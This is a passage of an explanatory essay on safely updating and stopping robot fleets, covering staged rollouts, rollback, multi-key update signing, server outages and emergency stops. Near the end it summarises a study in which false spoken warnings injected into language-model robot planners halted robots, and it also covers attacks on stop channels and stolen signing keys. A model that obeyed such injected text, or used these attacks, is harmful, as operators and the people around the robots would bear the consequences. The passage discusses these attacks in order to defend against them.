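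Testing a new version on robots may also raise a legal problem. Qin, Boukhers and colleagues (2026) point out in *ICAN-DEPLOY* that ordinary canary systems change the digital fingerprint that identifies a robot's software. If a safety certificate refers to that fingerprint, the safest practice is to recertify the robot for every trial, which they consider too expensive. Their system calculates the fingerprint from the names of a robot's abilities, such as "grasp", without the version numbers. The fingerprint stayed the same through 100 trial releases on a simulated robot arm, but they left tests on real robots for later.

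This does more to reduce paperwork than to improve safety. A new version of "grasp" could make a robot squeeze twice as hard under the same certificate, so regulators would have to be satisfied that the trial was a good enough check.

### Urgent repairs

While a repair is in trials, the robots without it keep the old flaw. Suppose the provider in the worked example gives each repair to 100 robots on the first day, 1,000 on the second and everyone on the third. With five repairs a year, the delay causes about 9 extra incidents. If one repair every ten years would cause 1,000 incidents without trials, and the problem shows up in the first 100 robots, the trials prevent an average of 99 incidents a year, which clearly justifies the delay.

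Waiting until a repair is almost certainly safe would leave most robots unrepaired for too long. If the provider kept the stove repair on 100 robots for 300 days to look for a fault as rare as the one it fixes, the other 9,900, still unrepaired, would cause about 297 incidents in the meantime.

Robot companies publish little about which changes may skip rollout stages. Figure, which had built more than 350 of its third-generation humanoids, says it can send new behaviours to its entire fleet at once, but doesn't say whether it tries them on a few robots first. Waymo took 12 days to install even an urgent school-bus correction. Bensoussan's design sends every release to a test site, then to "a canary or two" (robots that get the release early), then to the rest. Bensoussan's *Updating robots in the field* (2026) also advises companies to be able to send a fix to the whole fleet on the day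 they have it. Going through every stage within that day leaves only hours for each. Even a full day's trial on two canaries has a 95% chance of revealing a fault only if the fault strikes more than three-quarters of robots in a day.

A provider can avoid much of this conflict by restricting the robots first. It could put a ban on carrying things in kitchens into force within an hour, then take two weeks to test the stove repair in trials.

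Returning to a version that the whole fleet used last week is also a good candidate for skipping stages, because that version already has a long record. Being small is a poor reason for a change to skip them, as CrowdStrike learned from its faulty file. A flaw that attackers are already exploiting may justify sending out a barely tested repair, but trying the repair on 100 robots for a few hours first would still show whether it stops robots from starting.

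### A stored earlier version

A robot can keep two complete copies of its software. It runs one copy while writing the update over the other, then restarts from the updated copy. If the updated copy fails, the robot goes back to the first. Automation World's *Industrial IoT Security*, written by two suppliers of such systems, describes a version with the copies on separate memory cards. A timer called a watchdog switches cards if the new software repeatedly fails to signal that it is working. The device can recover without a network or a technician, unlike many of the computers in the CrowdStrike outage.

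Automatically returning to an earlier software version protects only against faults that the health check detects. A robot that puts plastic on stoves starts normally and reports that it is healthy, so somebody has to notice the problem and order the return. The suppliers also warn that returning to an earlier version does not keep out unauthorised software.

The small computers that control motors and safety functions are harder to restore. In the robotics forum post *How are you handling firmware updates on fleet robots without bricking one?*, hadiaali says that the main software on a small fleet of warehouse robots updates and reverts over the air, but changing the motor controllers' firmware means plugging in a cable, which takes a full day for thirty robots. Another forum member's robots start new firmware once, keeping the old version as the default until the new one passes its tests.

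An attacker might also trick a robot into reinstalling an old version, which still has the flaws that later versions fixed. The Update Framework, a widely used design for secure updates, therefore stops devices from installing anything older than the newest version they have on record. A provider that uses it and wants to return to older software has to release that software again under a new version number.

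The provider of a hosted model has to keep the old version ready on its servers, which takes up expensive processors. The old version must also stay compatible with the robots' current software and with any notes the new version has written.

### Updates that need several signatures

If one signing key is enough to approve an update, whoever steals it can sign software for the whole fleet. The Update Framework lets a company require signatures from several keys, such as any two out of three. If each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year and the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least two is about 0.03%. If 5% of thefts take all three keys at once, perhaps because everyone keeps them in the same office, the chance rises to about 0.08%. A commercial tool already requires two signatures by default for production releases and one for test builds, according to the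 manual page *fioctl keys tuf updates set-threshold*.

The framework also separates keys by purpose. The most important ones, called root keys, determine which other keys are valid, and should stay on devices that are never connected to a network. A server needs some keys constantly, for example to confirm that a list of updates is recent, but robots must not accept software approved with those keys alone, so a thief who takes one can do little harm. If thieves get enough root keys, though, the specification advises assuming that they control the machines, and describes a safe recovery as nearly impossible.

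Uptane adapts this approach for cars by using two separate stores. People control the first, which holds the software and doesn't change often. An automated server runs the second and decides which software each car should install. The car's main computer installs an update only if both stores have approved it, so breaking into the automated server is not enough to install malicious software on that computer. Some of the car's smaller computers are too weak to check both approvals. Uptane's deployment guide warns that an attacker with the automated server's key and access to the car's internal network could install malicious software on those.

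Requiring several signatures doesn't help if the signers approve a harmful update. Uptane's scope doesn't include malicious code hidden in a trusted package, and a signature check won't catch an honest mistake either. An attacker can also block updates without any keys, although a device that uses The Update Framework should detect that they aren't arriving. A company that requires two signatures must also be able to reach two signers at any hour to release an urgent fix.

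Signing with offline keys protects on-device models more than hosted ones. An on-device model is a file, so people can sign it before any robot runs it. A hosted model produces new movements several times a second, too often for people to approve each one. A provider could make its servers refuse to load a model without two signatures, which would stop someone who had stolen one engineer's password, but an intruder with full control of the server could still skip the check or replace the model's outputs.

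### When the server is withdrawn

In their slides, Bogle and Corpuz summarize the risk of a central server as "Cloud Dependency = Blast Radius". According to the talk's abstract, Agility's software for planning and running its robots' work is in a commercial cloud, and the engineers expect robots to lose their connection to it as they move around. Data stays on site until the connection returns. Commands must also be safe to deliver twice, because a command may be sent again if the first reply is lost. A robot can safely receive "go to shelf 4" twice, but repeating "move forward one metre" would move it too far.

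The slides rank fast recovery above preventing failures, which is sensible when a failure leaves a robot idle in a warehouse but less convincing when a robot has already dropped something on a person. The slides include no figures for how often Agility's robots fail or how quickly they recover.

The review *Physical AI* (2026) notes that over-the-air repair cannot replace on-device protection while a hazard is unfolding. Limits on force and speed built into the robot work no matter what the model commands, though they wouldn't stop it from putting a plastic can on a stove. Figure has also given its robots "fallback ladders", which let them keep working at reduced performance or recover safely after a less serious fault.

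A household robot might have three fallbacks for when it loses its connection to the central model. It would first use a small onboard model to try to put down whatever it was holding. If it couldn't do that safely, it would hold still and sound an alarm. If its battery ran low, it would lower itself to the floor. The small model would need its own over-the-air updates, and engineers might know little about its flaws because robots would rarely use it. The provider could learn more by deliberately disconnecting a few robots at a time, before an outage forces the whole fleet to rely on the fallbacks at once.

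Stopping in place, the simplest thing a robot can do, isn't always safe. On March 31, 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China. A traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more, and police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that passengers were stranded for hours and that online videos showed other vehicles had run into some of the cars, although police reported no injuries.

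### Quick to restrict, slow to permit

These designs can be combined by requiring fewer checks to restrict the robots than to let them do more. An order to stop or restrict the robots can reach all of them at once with one person's approval. A change that lets them do more has to pass through stages and needs several signatures, because a mistake there can injure people, while a mistaken restriction usually results in some lost work.

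For this design to work, the robot must tell restrictions from permissions without trusting the server. Its onboard software could accept a short list of restrictions, such as a lower speed limit, a smaller working area, or no new tasks. Everything else would count as a permission, including lifting a restriction. A new model would also count as a permission, even if its makers meant it to be more cautious, because the robot can't check that it is.

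A hosted model could still change quickly, but only within limits stored on the robot. The provider could take less than a day to correct how the robot recognises stoves. Letting the robot grip harder or enter a nursery would require a slower update signed with several offline keys. An intruder on the server would face the same limits but could still do harm within them. The parts of this design exist separately, but no robot operator seems to have published a test of them together.

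The weakness of an emergency stop is that an attacker may want the robots to stop. *To Make a Robot Secure* (Bonaci, Herron and colleagues, 2015) reports that a single network message could trigger the emergency stop on a remotely operated surgical robot. The stop protects patients when something goes wrong, but an attacker could use it to interrupt an operation. *Security Landscape for Robotics* (2019) gives the example of a company that halts a competitor's factory by attacking the factory's software emergency stop.

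If a language model decides when a robot stops, an attacker may not need access to the stop order. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) gave four models short false warnings, as if the robot had heard them, while the models planned a simulated home robot's actions. "Robot must stop immediately" halted the robot in 34% of tests overall, and false warnings succeeded 98.3% of the time in the most vulnerable setting. Instructions to distrust such warnings weakened the attack but also made the models less responsive to real dangers. The study tested decisions about artificial pictures, not physical robots. Still, it is a good reason to send fleet-wide stop orders through a separate, authenticated channel rather than as words for the model to interpret.

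Authentication doesn't help if someone steals the key that signs stop orders. The provider could limit the damage by making each order expire after an hour and having robots refuse another from the same key that day. A longer stop would need a second person's approval. The provider could also give each group of robots its own stop key, but it would then need every key to stop all the robots in a real emergency. These protections would fail if robots stopped whenever they lost contact with the server, because anyone who could cut the connection could stop them.

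Even a genuine stop order is dangerous for a robot carrying boiling water. Suppose that at any moment a sudden stop would cause an incident for one robot in 1,000. Stopping all 10,000 at once would cause about 10 incidents. If the robots instead had ten more minutes to finish their tasks, the stove flaw would cause about 0.007 incidents in that time. But if an intruder were making each robot cause an incident every ten hours, there would be about 167 incidents in those ten minutes. The provider therefore needs separate orders for "finish and park" and "stop now", and someone has to choose between them quickly.

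A stop command is hardest to define for a robot that has to balance. An industrial arm bolted to the floor can usually stop safely when it loses power, but a 150-pound humanoid may fall on somebody, as Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* explains. The emergency stop on a legged robot from Rainbow Robotics makes the joints resist movement without holding a position, and the company's *Emergency Stop and Recovery Procedures* warns that the robot may sink to the ground.

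*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) proposes that the robot estimate whether it can stop safely from its current position. If it can, it uses a learned stopping movement. Otherwise, it stiffens its joints to soften the fall. Only the robot can make this estimate in time, so a fleet-wide order should tell each robot to reach a safe state and let its onboard software choose the movements. According to ISO, an international safety standard for industrial robots that balance actively is still a committee draft under review.
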